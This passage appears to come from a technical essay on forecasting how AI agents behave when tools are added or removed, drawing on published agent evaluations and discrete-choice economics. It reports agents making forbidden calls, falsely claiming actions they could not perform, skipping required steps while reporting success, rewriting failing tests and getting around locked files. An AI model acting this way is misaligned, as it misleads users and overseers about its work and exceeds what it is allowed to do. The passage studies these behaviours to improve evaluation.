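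Yu and colleagues emphasise the difference between attempting a forbidden action and completing it, but their main figures for it are hard to interpret. On requests that required arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs and completed one in 41%. They conclude that enforcement stopped nearly half of the unsafe attempts. But they also describe the 41% as the rate in the version of the bank that let forbidden transfers through, which had no enforcement. Both figures may instead cover all 100 runs with tools, half of which had blocking. If Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs in each version, and every attempt succeeded where the software allowed it, Llama would have completed one in exactly 41% of all runs. The gap between the figures would then reflect how many runs had blocking rather than a property of the agent.

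Cartagena and Teixeira compared runs with and without blocking. Under the neutral prompt, the share of runs with a forbidden call differed by at most 4.5 percentage points for any model, which is within the range of chance. They interpret this as no detectable deterrent effect. Blocking did reduce the share of runs in which a model revealed personal details obtained through a forbidden call, by 6 points for Claude and by up to 31 for the others.

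The scoring could hardly have detected a deterrent effect, because a run counted as unsafe from the first forbidden call, and the agent learned about the block only when the software rejected that call. Measuring deterrence would require counting further attempts after the first rejection or telling the agent about the block in advance.

If an agent doesn't know whether a block exists, it should make first attempts at the same rate with or without the block. A developer can therefore give a coding agent a shell that rejects deletions, count the runs in which the agent tries to delete something, and multiply by the chance that an attempt would otherwise succeed. This predicts how many runs would include a deletion if the shell allowed them. The agent's behavior after the first rejection is less informative, since it may give up or look for another way to finish the task.

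The estimate could still be wrong if the agent expects a block. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, Claude recognised a jailbreak and resolved not to help bypass security, but then requested four passwords and keys. It reasoned that the system's access controls would decide whether the user had permission. The software blocked the calls. An agent that reasons like this may make more attempts when it believes someone else is checking, so a developer who removes the check should also consider what the agent will believe afterwards.

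### Predicting the direction of the change

More tools, more pressure or more encouragement do not always produce more harmful actions. In Yu and colleagues' results, Mistral broke no rules on plain requests and broke some on every other kind. Llama, however, attempted or completed forbidden transfers in 63% of runs with plain requests but in only 12% of runs with emergencies. A forecast for Llama based on Mistral's results would have wrongly predicted more violations in emergencies.

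Gringras found an even clearer reversal between models on questions about sycophancy. With the scaffold that split questions into parts, the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. The average across all five models with data rose by just 0.4 points, so it was a poor forecast for either of these models.

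DeepSeek's results in Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment show how such a reversal can arise. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, the share of runs with a forbidden call fell from 79% to 50%, while it rose for every other model. One can split this share into two parts:

share of runs with a forbidden call = share with any call × share of those with a forbidden call.

| DeepSeek V3.2 | Runs with any call | Of these, runs with a forbidden call | All runs with a forbidden call |
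|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 93% | 86% | 79% |
| Encouraging prompt | 65% | 78% | 50% |

Most of the fall came from DeepSeek using its tools less often, which nobody has explained. When it did use them, it was only slightly more careful. A forecaster who separately predicted how often and how carefully the model would use its tools could tell which prediction was wrong, and would know that the improvement might vanish if the model went back to using its tools normally.

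The same split changes how to interpret Claude's low rate. Claude made no tool call in 74% of runs with the neutral prompt, and in the remaining runs its share of forbidden calls was close to the other models'. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that its advantage came mainly from avoiding tools rather than from better judgement about which calls were allowed. But the requests were mostly manipulative attempts to get confidential records, so making no tool call may itself have been good judgement. Leaving out the runs without calls removes Claude's most complete refusals from the comparison. A forecaster could check whether Claude avoids tools in general by measuring how often it uses them on legitimate requests.

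A new tool can also lower the rate of a harmful action by giving the agent something else to do. Suppose an agent that processes invoices finds signs of fraud and can only email a regulator or carry on working. In a simple model of choice, each option has a weight, and the agent picks it with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total. If emailing the regulator has weight 1 and carrying on has weight 4, the agent emails the regulator in 1/(1 + 4) = 20% of runs. If the developer then adds a tool for alerting the company's own compliance office, and this option has weight 5, the rate falls to 1/(1 + 4 + 5) = 10%.

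This model assumes that the new tool draws on the existing options in proportion to their weights. That is doubtful here, because alerting the compliance office is much more like contacting the regulator than like ignoring the fraud. If the agent uses the tool only in runs where it would have reported the fraud anyway, and switches in nine out of ten of those, it contacts the regulator in 2% of runs and still ignores the fraud in 80%. Under both assumptions, the new tool makes the agent contact the regulator less often, but the forecast is 10% under the first and 2% under the second.

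*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) placed agents in staged situations where they came across apparent misconduct. The agents reported it to outsiders less often when they had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow, which gave them more obvious things to do instead. A workflow is also an instruction, so adding tools alone may not produce the same reduction.

In PropensityBench, Sehwag and colleagues tested how agents behave when the permitted tool doesn't work. Every valid call to it returned an error, with a message making clear that the agent was not at fault. The agent could then either use the dangerous tool to finish its task or give up. The measured rates of dangerous tool use are probably too high for a product in which the permitted tool usually works, since most agents would complete the task before they had any reason to consider the alternative. The rates are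 more relevant to a developer who plans to remove a tool, or whose tools often fail.

Whether a forecast of "more harm" is correct can also depend on the baseline. Suppose the coding agent deletes files in 4% of runs when it has a shell, but in only 1% when it also has a tool for moving files to an archive. Giving both tools to the read-only agent, which can't delete anything, raises the rate from 0% to 1%. If the agent already has the shell, adding the archive tool lowers the rate from 4% to 1%. A developer who adds both tools at once will see the small rise but won't be able to tell that the archive tool prevented most of the deletions. Also running the agent with only the shell, on a copy of the files, would separate the two effects.

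## Removed tools and tools that are not needed

When a developer removes a tool, the agent may not go back to behaving as it did before it had the tool, and adding a tool can change an agent's behavior even if its tasks don't need it. Forecasts that assume otherwise are natural but can be badly wrong, for different reasons in each case.

### Tools the question does not need

Paturi and colleagues tested the forecast of no change with 500 pairs of questions in ten domains, each with one tool, such as a weather lookup. One question in each pair needs the tool, such as what the weather in Paris is now. The other is a general-knowledge question on the same subject, such as which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. Six models answered the general-knowledge questions without the tool, with it, and with it after they had already used it for the paired question. Nobody told the models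 to use or avoid the tool. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the six, marked the answers.

The table gives the percentage of general-knowledge questions that each model answered correctly. The last column shows how often the model called the unneeded tool when there was no earlier call and no extra instruction.

| Model | No tool | Unneeded tool | Unneeded tool, after an earlier call | Unneeded tool, extra instruction | Called the tool |
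|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 39.0 | 64.4 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 56.0 | 93.8 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 63.2 | 93.4 | 26.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 94.4 | 95.2 | 2.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 97.6 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 65.2 | 83.6 | 76.0 |
| All six | 98.2 | 63.5 | 69.5 | 88.0 | 24.6 |

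Adding the tool lowered the average share of correct answers from 98.2% to 63.5%, a drop of about 35 points. That average would have been a good forecast only for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grok 4.1 Fast lost nothing, and Flash-Lite lost 76 points.

Unnecessary tool calls can't explain most of Flash-Lite's errors. It called the tool in 39 of 500 trials but got 383 answers wrong, so at least 344 of the wrong answers came without a call. For example, it correctly named an anemometer when it had no tool, but replied that it could only provide weather information when the weather tool was available. Llama called the tool in most trials, so unnecessary calls probably caused more of its errors.

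Paturi and colleagues suggest that some models treat a narrow tool as a limit on what they may answer. To test this, they added an instruction that tools are optional and don't restrict the kinds of questions the model can answer. The instruction recovered about 70% of the lost answers without giving the models any new facts, which supports their explanation.

The instruction also changed how the models handled questions that did need the tool. GPT-OSS called the tool for 72.4% of these questions, down from 94.4%, and its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 86.8% even though it called the tool as often as before, so fewer tool calls can't explain the drop. Llama's accuracy rose from 35.0% to 87.2%. A developer who adds such an instruction therefore needs a new forecast for the tasks the tool is meant for.

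An earlier call to the tool had mixed effects. The models had lost 1,056 answers when the tool became available. After an earlier call, they recovered 410 of these but lost 232 others that they had kept when the tool became available. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score changed by only 2.4 points, although it recovered 74 answers and lost 86. Each question ran once per condition, so some of these changes may be random. Still, a forecast should state whether the agent will already have used the tool in the same conversation.

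The losses also varied by subject. The median model answered 37% of questions about indefinite integrals correctly when it had a tool for definite integrals. Paturi and colleagues think the harm is greatest when the tool's function is closely related to the question. Their results on measurement questions don't fit this explanation well. The median model scored 91% in that domain, even though a unit converter could directly answer one of the questions, how many metres are in a kilometre.

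A 76-point drop over 500 questions is too large to be due to chance. The main limitation is narrow coverage. Each model had only one tool at a time, the questions needed only short answers, and none of the models was at the frontier in late 2026. Two of the six models hardly changed, so newer ones may not change either. A developer can check this by asking the agent only 50 questions, with and without the new tool. If the tool made no difference, the agent would be unlikely to lose six correct answers and gain none (*p* ≈ 0.03).

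### When a needed tool is missing

If a developer removes a tool and restores everything else to how it was before the tool was added, the agent will behave as it did then. The model doesn't remember the tool from one run to the next unless the scaffold stores a record of it. In practice, something else has usually changed. The system prompt may still mention the tool, users may have started asking for things that require it, or the developer may have switched to a newer model. Often the agent has no earlier behaviour to return to, because the model's maker trained it with tools that the developer never provides.

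In 2025 the AI research lab Transluce reported in *Investigating truthfulness in a prerelease o3 model* that an early version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code that it had no means of running. Researchers have since measured how often other models falsely claim to have used tools.

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that each required a specific tool, from a set of 296, and then withheld that tool. With no tools at all, Llama-3.1-8B invented a tool or its output in 62.5% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 34.8%. The newer Qwen3-8B did so in only 4.1%, but when it had an unrelated tool, it misused that tool or invented another in 36.2%. The two sets of requests were worded differently, so the unrelated tool may not account for the whole increase. The higher figure is still more relevant to tool removal, because an agent that loses one tool usually keeps others.

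Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, ran three models on 2,327 tasks and then removed the tools that all the successful runs had used. This produced 1,036 tasks that should have been impossible, and human checkers confirmed that about 94% of a sample of 283 were. Each model had to decide before starting whether it could do the task. The table shows how often some of the models chose to go ahead anyway.

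| Model | Success on original tasks | Carried on without the needed tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% |

Success on the original tasks poorly predicted whether a model would stop when it should. Qwen3.5-9B completed more of them than GPT-5.5 but was three times as likely to carry on when it should have stopped. The rate also varied by type of task, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash carrying on in 29.4% of function-calling tasks and 99.1% of simulated customer-service tasks.

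An agent that carries on may try another tool and then admit failure, so these rates don't measure dishonesty. If a product's prompt doesn't ask the agent to check for missing tools, the agent could carry on more often than these models did. Several models also gave correct answers without the tools they needed, which Cheng and colleagues see as a sign that the models had learned the datasets. Removing a tool would look less harmful on such tasks than it is on new ones.

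Cheng and colleagues found that turning on reasoning helped models notice that a task was impossible, but Yin and colleagues found that it raised Qwen3-8B's rate of invented or misused tools from 36.2% to 56.8% when the model had an unrelated tool. The results may differ because Cheng and colleagues told their models to judge whether the task was possible, which focused the models' reasoning on that question.

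Stronger models still make this mistake. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model did better than any other Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty. But it scored only 84.8% on prompts that asked for an unavailable tool, below Claude Opus 4.7's 89.5%. Ordinary users encounter the problem too, and Anthropic's March 2026 help page *Claude is producing links that don't work* warns that Claude sometimes falsely claims to have sent emails.

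Agents can also skip a step when they no longer have the tool for it. *TRACE* (2026) describes a car assistant whose rules required it to raise the fan speed when turning on the front defroster. When the researchers removed the fan-speed tool, the assistant skipped that step and reported that the defroster was on. A grader who read only the final message would have counted this as a success. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset for detecting false statements in agents' answers, has a separate label for answers that claim an action no available tool can perform. When a tool is removed, forecasters should predict such false claims separately from task failures.

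If a developer forbids a tool in the prompt but doesn't remove it, the agent can still call it. In an informal trial in *How do you know an LLM actually used its tools*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Qwen3 had instructions never to call its search tool but called it anyway when asked for the population of Tokyo.

### Habits left by training

Removing a tool doesn't change the model's weights, so the model keeps whatever habits it formed while training with tools. Yin and colleagues measured this by training Qwen2.5-7B on tool tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. After training, the model invented tools in 90.2% of the cases where it had none, up from 34.8%. The same training also improved its score on a separate test of tool use, from 13.6 to 23.5.

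Most of the increase depended on training the model to reason before acting. When Yin and colleagues left out the reasoning step, the rate rose only to 41.4%. Training on mathematics problems without tools also raised the rate, so the model was not simply repeating a habit tied to particular tools. A forecaster therefore can't rule out invented tool use just because the removed tool was absent from training.

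Prompting the trained model not to use tools it didn't have did little to correct the habit, lowering the rate from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on examples of honest and invented answers lowered the rate to 55.8%, but the model's score on the original tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

Other habits depend on a tool's name and format. Kim and colleagues trained their household agents with 13 tools, then tested them with the same functions regrouped into five. One version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained with one-line tool descriptions, completed 2.7% of the tasks with the regrouped tools, compared with 13.5% for the same model before this training.

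The study also used a stronger training method with three scaffolds. The minimal scaffold gave one-line tool descriptions, the intermediate one added a list of valid tools at every step, and the most detailed one also explained when and why to use each tool and tracked what the agent was carrying.

| Scaffold during training and testing | Drop in success after regrouping | Invalid tool calls after regrouping |
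|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 47.8 points | 81.2% |
| Intermediate | 45.2 points | 75.1% |
| Richest | 17.3 points | 4.3% |

Many of the invalid calls used names such as GoToLocation and GoToDiningTable, which were in neither the old set of tools nor the new one. Agents with the intermediate scaffold made these mistakes even though the scaffold listed the valid tools at every step. Switching to a richer scaffold after training also worked less well than training with it from the start. So a developer can't assume that better documentation will make a trained agent adapt to new tools. The models were small by 2026 standards, but Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a simulated online shop.

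Li and colleagues found a tool-specific weakness in Kimi K3, a much stronger model. In the OpenHands scaffold, Kimi K3 kept sending edit commands without the required text, and the scaffold stopped 48 runs as a result. The model avoided this error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. Li and colleagues didn't test whether training caused the error.

In their other results, models did not always work best with their maker's own tools. Claude Opus 5 did best in Anthropic's Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, but scored 7.9 points higher in OpenHands on the third. GPT-6 Astra never got its highest score in OpenAI's Codex. Familiarity with a scaffold may help a model, but the scaffold's faults can outweigh that benefit.

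Safety habits can fail to transfer to new tools even when skills do. Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models as office assistants that should ask for confirmation before any irreversible action. On an online-shopping domain with unfamiliar tools, Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 74% to 83%. But its habit of asking for confirmation depended on the names of the office tools, and it lost much of that habit on the new ones. Labelling the new tools by their effects, such as whether an action was destructive, helped only a little. A forecaster who saw only the higher success rate might wrongly expect the model to be more cautious too.

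### Separate forecasts for adding and removing

If adding a tool has effect Δ, removing it has effect −Δ, as long as the model, tasks and scaffold stay fixed. A developer who has measured one effect therefore knows the other, unless the model has since trained with the tool or users have changed what they ask for.

Suppose users ask an assistant to book a table in 1% of conversations, before it has a booking tool. In a quarter of these cases, or 0.25% of all conversations, it falsely claims to have made the booking. The developer adds the tool, and booking requests grow to 20% of conversations. If the developer then removes the tool and users keep asking, the same assistant will make false claims in 5% of all conversations, 20 times the original rate.

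Adding an unneeded tool also tests a different skill from removing a needed one. The agent has to ignore an unneeded tool and answer anyway, but when a needed tool is missing, it has to notice and say so. Kovalenko and Redchych found that training a small model to decline when a tool was missing didn't teach it to decline requests unrelated to its tools. The model had learned to respond to a particular cue and didn't apply the habit to a different one.

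Either change is easier to forecast if you know which tools the model trained with, their names and formats, and whether the training included cases with missing tools and questions that needed no tool. Refusals in the training data also matter. Kovalenko and Redchych found that refusals in widely used public datasets taught a small model not to call tools at all. Its accuracy on one part of an outside benchmark fell from 88.0% to 31.4%, while its results on familiar tasks looked perfect. Filtering out the refusals raised accuracy to 84.8%.

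Developers who buy access to a model rarely have this information, but they can test for the habits. Besides renaming a tool, they can withhold it from a few tasks that need it and see whether the agent admits that it can't finish. This test should leave the agent's other tools in place and use the same system prompt as the product, because an agent that is honest when it has no tools may still misuse an unrelated tool when it has one.

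## Forecasts built from an agent's goals and competences

Withholding or renaming a tool shows how an agent handles changes to tools it knows, but not what it would do with a tool or permission it has never had. To predict that, a developer can ask what the agent seems to be trying to achieve, how well it could use the new tool or permission, and which action would best serve its goals. People predict each other's behavior this way every day, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett made it an explicit method.

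### The intentional stance

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. From the design stance, someone who knows the program follows its instructions to work out the reply. From the physical stance, they trace the machine's electrical state using the laws of physics. Even in 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for either method. An opponent did better to take the intentional stance and ask which move would be most sensible, given the rules, the position and the aim of winning. A language model is even harder to predict from its design, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training rather than from instructions someone wrote.

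*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes how to predict a system's behavior by treating it as rational. The forecaster works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predicts that it will do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true. As a first rule for beliefs, Dennett suggests assuming that the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. This rule is easier to apply to an AI agent than to a person, because the developer can read the system prompt, the tool descriptions and every file the agent has opened. What the model learned in training is harder to establish.

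This method is useful for forecasting because it needs no record of how the agent has handled the particular choice before. If a mouse can see a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without knowing how it has performed in mazes. A developer can reason the same way about the coding agent that has only ever had read-only access. If its runs suggest that it strongly prioritizes making tests pass and gives little weight to how, the developer should expect it to rewrite a test that keeps failing once it has a shell.

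Predictions from the intentional stance are usually coarse. Dennett points out that in a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are worth considering, so a forecaster can rule out most moves even without being able to pick the right one. Similarly, a forecaster can't predict a stock trader's exact orders but may be able to predict that the trader won't buy utilities today. Forecasts about an AI agent should be similarly coarse. It is reasonable to predict that the agent will try to get around a locked file, but predicting the exact command it will type is mostly guesswork.

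Dennett calls such predictions "very precarious". The forecaster may be wrong about the system's goals or information, several actions may be equally sensible, and the system may have a flaw that makes it do something foolish. When a prediction fails, people first revise their view of what the system knew or wanted, and question its rationality only later. Enough revisions can make any behaviour fit. Dennett's example is a lectern described as believing it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we chose the beliefs and desires to match what we already knew.

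A prediction evaluation guards against this because the forecaster has to specify the agent's goals before the agent runs. If the resulting forecast does no better than "nothing will change", the goals have added no predictive value, as with the lectern.

### From goals to probabilities

A scored forecast needs a probability, and the intentional stance by itself only names a sensible action. A standard model of choice supplies the rest. It gives each option *i* a utility *u<sub>i</sub>*, a number for how well the option serves the agent's goals, and sets the probability of choosing it to

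*P*(*i*) = exp(*u<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*u<sub>j</sub>*),

where the sum runs over all the available options. The weights in the earlier example of an agent that finds signs of fraud were values of exp(*u*). With only two options, the formula reduces to σ(*u*<sub>1</sub> − *u*<sub>2</sub>), the same S-shaped curve that item response theory uses for success on a task.

The formula follows if an option's appeal in each run is *u* plus a random amount, the agent takes the option that appeals most, and the random amounts are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The random amounts stand for all the differences between runs that the forecaster hasn't measured, such as the wording of a request.

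Suppose a coding agent needs a file that it isn't allowed to open. It can report the problem (*u* = 1) or guess what the file contains (*u* = 0). It therefore reports in 73% of runs and guesses in 27%. The developer then considers letting it change the file's access settings. Doing so is worth 3 to the agent if it succeeds and carries a cost of 0.5 whether it succeeds or not. If *c* is the agent's competence, meaning its chance of success, the new option has utility

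*u* = 3*c* − 0.5.

At 90% competence this is 2.2, so the agent uses the permission in exp(2.2) / [exp(2.2) + exp(1) + exp(0)] = 71% of runs. The table also shows results for a less competent agent and for a cost of 3, perhaps because training or the system prompt discourages such changes.

| Competence and cost | Utility of the new option | Uses it | Reports | Guesses | Uses it successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
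| No permission | – | – | 73% | 27% | – |
| 90%, cost 0.5 | 2.2 | 71% | 21% | 8% | 64% |
| 30%, cost 0.5 | 0.4 | 29% | 52% | 19% | 9% |
| 90%, cost 3 | −0.3 | 17% | 61% | 22% | 15% |

Competence affects the last column twice, because a less competent agent tries less often and also fails more often when it tries. Cutting competence to a third therefore cuts successful use to about a seventh. In *r* = *a* × *p* × *c*, the propensity *p* partly depends on *c*, so a forecaster who estimates the two separately and then changes only one will get the wrong answer.

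Strictly, the agent's choice depends on how likely it *thinks* it is to succeed. An agent that expects to succeed in 90% of attempts but succeeds in only 30% will use the permission in 71% of runs and succeed in 21% of all runs. This kind of overconfidence might explain why Qwen3.5-9B carried on with three-quarters of the tasks that Cheng and colleagues had made impossible.

Some of these numbers are easy to get from the initial evaluations. If the agent reports in 73% of runs and guesses in 27%, the difference between the two utilities is ln(73/27), or about 1. Only differences in utility affect the forecast, so the forecaster can set the utility of guessing to zero. The value of 3 and the cost of 0.5 are harder to estimate because the agent has never had the option, and a mistake in either changes the forecast. If the true utility of the new option is 1.2 instead of 2.2, the agent uses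 it in 47% of runs instead of 71%.

The usual solution is to describe every option by the same features, such as its chance of success, the number of steps it takes and whether a rule discourages it. The forecaster estimates how much each feature matters from the agent's choices among the old options, then uses those estimates to calculate the utility of the new one. This works only if the old options differ enough in those features. For example, if no rule discouraged any of the old options, the agent's choices can't show how much such a rule would affect its behavior.

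### Red buses and blue buses

The formula has a well-known flaw. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company then introduces a blue bus, identical except for its colour. All three options have the same utility, so the formula gives each a third of the commuters. It predicts that driving will fall from 50% to 33%, although no driver has a new reason to switch. In reality, the two buses would share the old bus passengers, and half the commuters would still drive.

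The mistake follows from independence from irrelevant alternatives, the property that the ratio between the probabilities of any two options stays the same whatever else is available. Under the formula, a new option must therefore take the same proportion from every existing one. The formula's derivation assumes that the random parts of the options' appeal are independent, but whatever puts someone off the red bus on a wet morning also puts them off the blue bus.

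Agents often have several tools that do the same job. Suppose the blocked agent can change the access settings with either a shell command or a dedicated settings tool, and each option has a utility of 2.2. The formula predicts that adding the second tool raises the share of runs in which the agent changes the settings from 71% to 83%. If the tools are perfect substitutes, the share should stay at 71% and be split between them. A developer who lists every tool as a separate option will therefore overestimate how often the agent does anything that several tools allow, including misconduct.

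Economists deal with this by grouping similar options into a nest. The choice then has two stages, first between kinds of action (change the settings, report, guess) and then between the tools for the chosen kind. In the simplest version, two tools with the same utility *u* have a combined weight of

2<sup>*λ*</sup> × exp(*u*),

where *λ* lies between 0 and 1. At *λ* = 1 the tools count as unrelated and the forecast is the original 83%. At *λ* = 0 they are perfect substitutes and it is 71%. At *λ* = 0.5 it is 77%.

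A developer can estimate *λ* before adding the new tool by giving the agent a renamed copy of a tool it already has, trying a few different descriptions for the copy, and seeing which options the agent then chooses less often.

The forecaster also has to decide, before the run, which options belong together. In the fraud example, that decision made the difference between forecasts of 10% and 2%. A nest chosen afterwards to fit the whistleblowing agents' behaviour would not have predicted that behaviour.

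### Forecasting ridership on BART

Economists have tested this model on commuters who gained a new option. In the early 1970s, San Francisco was building BART, an electric rail system, and the official forecast was that it would carry about 15% of journeys to work. *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (McFadden, 2002) explains that this forecast was loosely based on a gravity model, which assumes that travel between two zones grows with their size and falls with the travel time between them, much as gravity depends on mass and distance. The gravity model was poorly suited to predicting how people would respond to a new way to travel.

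Daniel McFadden, an economist who later won a Nobel Prize for this line of work, modelled individual commuters instead. His team surveyed people in 1972 and 1973, before BART was fully in use, and in 1975 reinterviewed those from the larger second survey. Kenneth Train's *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (1977) describes one of the models, which used the choices of 771 workers among four existing options: driving alone, sharing a car, walking to a bus and driving to a bus.

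The model made the utility of each option a weighted sum of features such as cost, walking time and time on board. Each minute of walking lowered an option's utility by 0.0689 and each minute on a bus by 0.0259, so commuters minded walking about 2.7 times as much as riding the bus. Ten extra minutes of walking halved the odds of choosing an option over any other. Since BART's journey times and fares were available, Train could calculate BART's utility with the same weights and add BART to the sum in the choice formula.

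McFadden reports that BART's forecast share of journeys to work was 6.3% and its actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. Train's paper complicates this famous success. Its first test treated walking, taking a bus and driving to BART as three separate options. A second test excluded walking to BART and the four people in the sample who had done it.

| Way to work | Predicted, all options | Actual, all options | Predicted, without walking to BART | Actual, without walking to BART |
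|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART, on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% | – | – |
| BART, by bus or car | 4.8% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| **All BART** | **12.3%** | **6.8%** | **6.3%** | **6.2%** |

McFadden's published figures for all four ways of travelling match the last two columns to the decimal. The well-known 6.3% therefore appears to leave out the option the model predicted worst. With every option included, the model predicted nearly twice as many BART riders as there were, and 12 times as many people walking to BART as actually did. Its ridership forecast was still closer than the official 15%.

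The remaining accuracy was also partly due to chance. Four people made up 0.63% of the sample, so it contained about 630 commuters, of whom roughly 40 rode BART and got to it by bus or car. Sampling error alone is therefore about 2 percentage points either way. In his published Nobel lecture, quoted by Pathak and Shi (2014) in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I*, McFadden called the team lucky to have been so accurate given the forecasts' standard errors. In the 2002 article he adds that they were partly "right for the wrong reasons", having overestimated both bus use and people's willingness to walk to public transport.

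Train looked for the causes. The red bus problem was an obvious candidate, since the model treated five kinds of public transport as unrelated options and overpredicted their combined share by 37%. Two nested models reduced the excess only to 35% and 22%, so substitution explained at most some of the error. Incorrect data probably caused the model to predict too many bus passengers. The researchers had calculated walking times to bus stops from a plan of the 1980 network, which included bus lines that didn't yet exist, so the times were too short.

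The biggest error came from features that nobody had measured. The model captures the average effect of such features with a constant for each option. No one in the first sample had used BART, so Train could not estimate its constants. He gave walking to BART the constant for walking to a bus, and driving to BART the constant for driving to a bus. When he later fitted the model to people who could use BART, walking to it was significantly less attractive than the bus constant implied, for reasons outside the model.

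A developer forecasting the use of a new tool has to borrow a constant from an old one in the same way, so the forecast depends heavily on which old tool the developer thinks the new one resembles. A tool for sending email may look like a tool for saving files, since both take some text and a destination, but an agent can overwrite a bad file and can't take back an email. If the agent has learned to be careful about irreversible actions, the constant for saving files will make the forecast too high. If it hasn't, the same constant may be about right.

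Pathak and Shi ran a stricter test of choice models when Boston changed which public schools each family could apply to. For a typical applicant to one kindergarten grade, the reform added three schools, removed sixteen and kept nine. In January 2014, before families submitted their choices, they published forecasts from the choice models and from a simple rule that didn't assume families were maximising anything. They report in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* (2017) that the simple rule did as well as the choice models for one of the two grades they studied.

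The choice models erred mainly because Pathak and Shi had mispredicted who would apply. With the actual applicants' characteristics, the models beat the simple rule. Refitting them to the new choices didn't significantly improve their predictions, so families' preferences seem to have stayed stable even though the options and the way the city presented them had changed.

A forecast of an agent's behavior also depends on the mix of tasks it will be given. A developer might know exactly how the agent chooses between reporting a blocked file and changing the file's settings, and still badly forecast how often it does each, because users bring different tasks once the agent has a new tool. Scoring the forecast twice, once with the predicted mix of tasks and once with the actual mix, helps show whether the error came from predicting the tasks or the agent's choices.

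### Whether an agent's goals are stable enough

A language model may not have goals that stay the same from one context to the next, whereas commuters who dislike walking on Monday probably dislike it on Tuesday too. If the model's goals don't stay the same, weights estimated with its old tools will be useless for new ones. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), which tested nine frontier models as agents, describes the coherence needed as verdicts that stay the same when only irrelevant details change, but change when something decisive does. The paper concludes that agents based on language models lack the prerequisites for this. It also cites work by Gausen and colleagues in which the phrasing of a question had a larger effect on whether a model disclosed that it was an AI than the choice of model, the language or the scenario did.

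*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that models' stated preferences don't act as incentives for their behavior. The pattern held across a range of recent models, which didn't include the latest frontier ones because of cost. A forecaster therefore shouldn't estimate an agent's utilities by asking what it prefers. Estimating them from the agent's choices avoids this problem, but the estimates may still be specific to the context in which it made those choices.

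An agent's goals can also change during a run. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that most leading models kept to their assigned goal under standard adversarial pressure. But when the context contained the record of a weaker agent that had drifted from its goal, they often adopted the drift instead of correcting it. Adding a tool that lets an agent see another agent's work, such as a shared memory, could therefore change its apparent goals as well as its options, and the choice model has no term for a change in goals.

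To find out how strongly an agent pursues a goal, one has to separate lack of effort from lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of capabilities − random score).

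A value of 1 means the model does as well as its capabilities allow, even if that isn't very well, and 0 means it does no better than acting at random.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave a slightly different reading each time. The model could measure a block as often as it liked and average the readings. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately the model estimated the height of a single block when that was its only job. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured just as accurately during the full task, and compared them with the towers it actually built.

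Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers 17 cm and the actual ones 16.5 cm. Goal-directedness (GD) is then 1.5/2 = 0.75. If a better measuring tool would raise the simulated average to 17.4 cm and GD stays the same, the forecast is 15 + 0.75 × 2.4 = 16.8 cm. Multiplying the success rates of separately tested steps, as in the chain model, assumes full effort and would have given too high a figure.

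Most of the eight models tested fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. Goal-directedness was fairly consistent across the tasks, so a value measured on one task is some guide to another. But the tasks all involved stacking blocks, and the tests excluded reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies. It is an open question whether the value also carries over to new tools or to the agents of late 2026.

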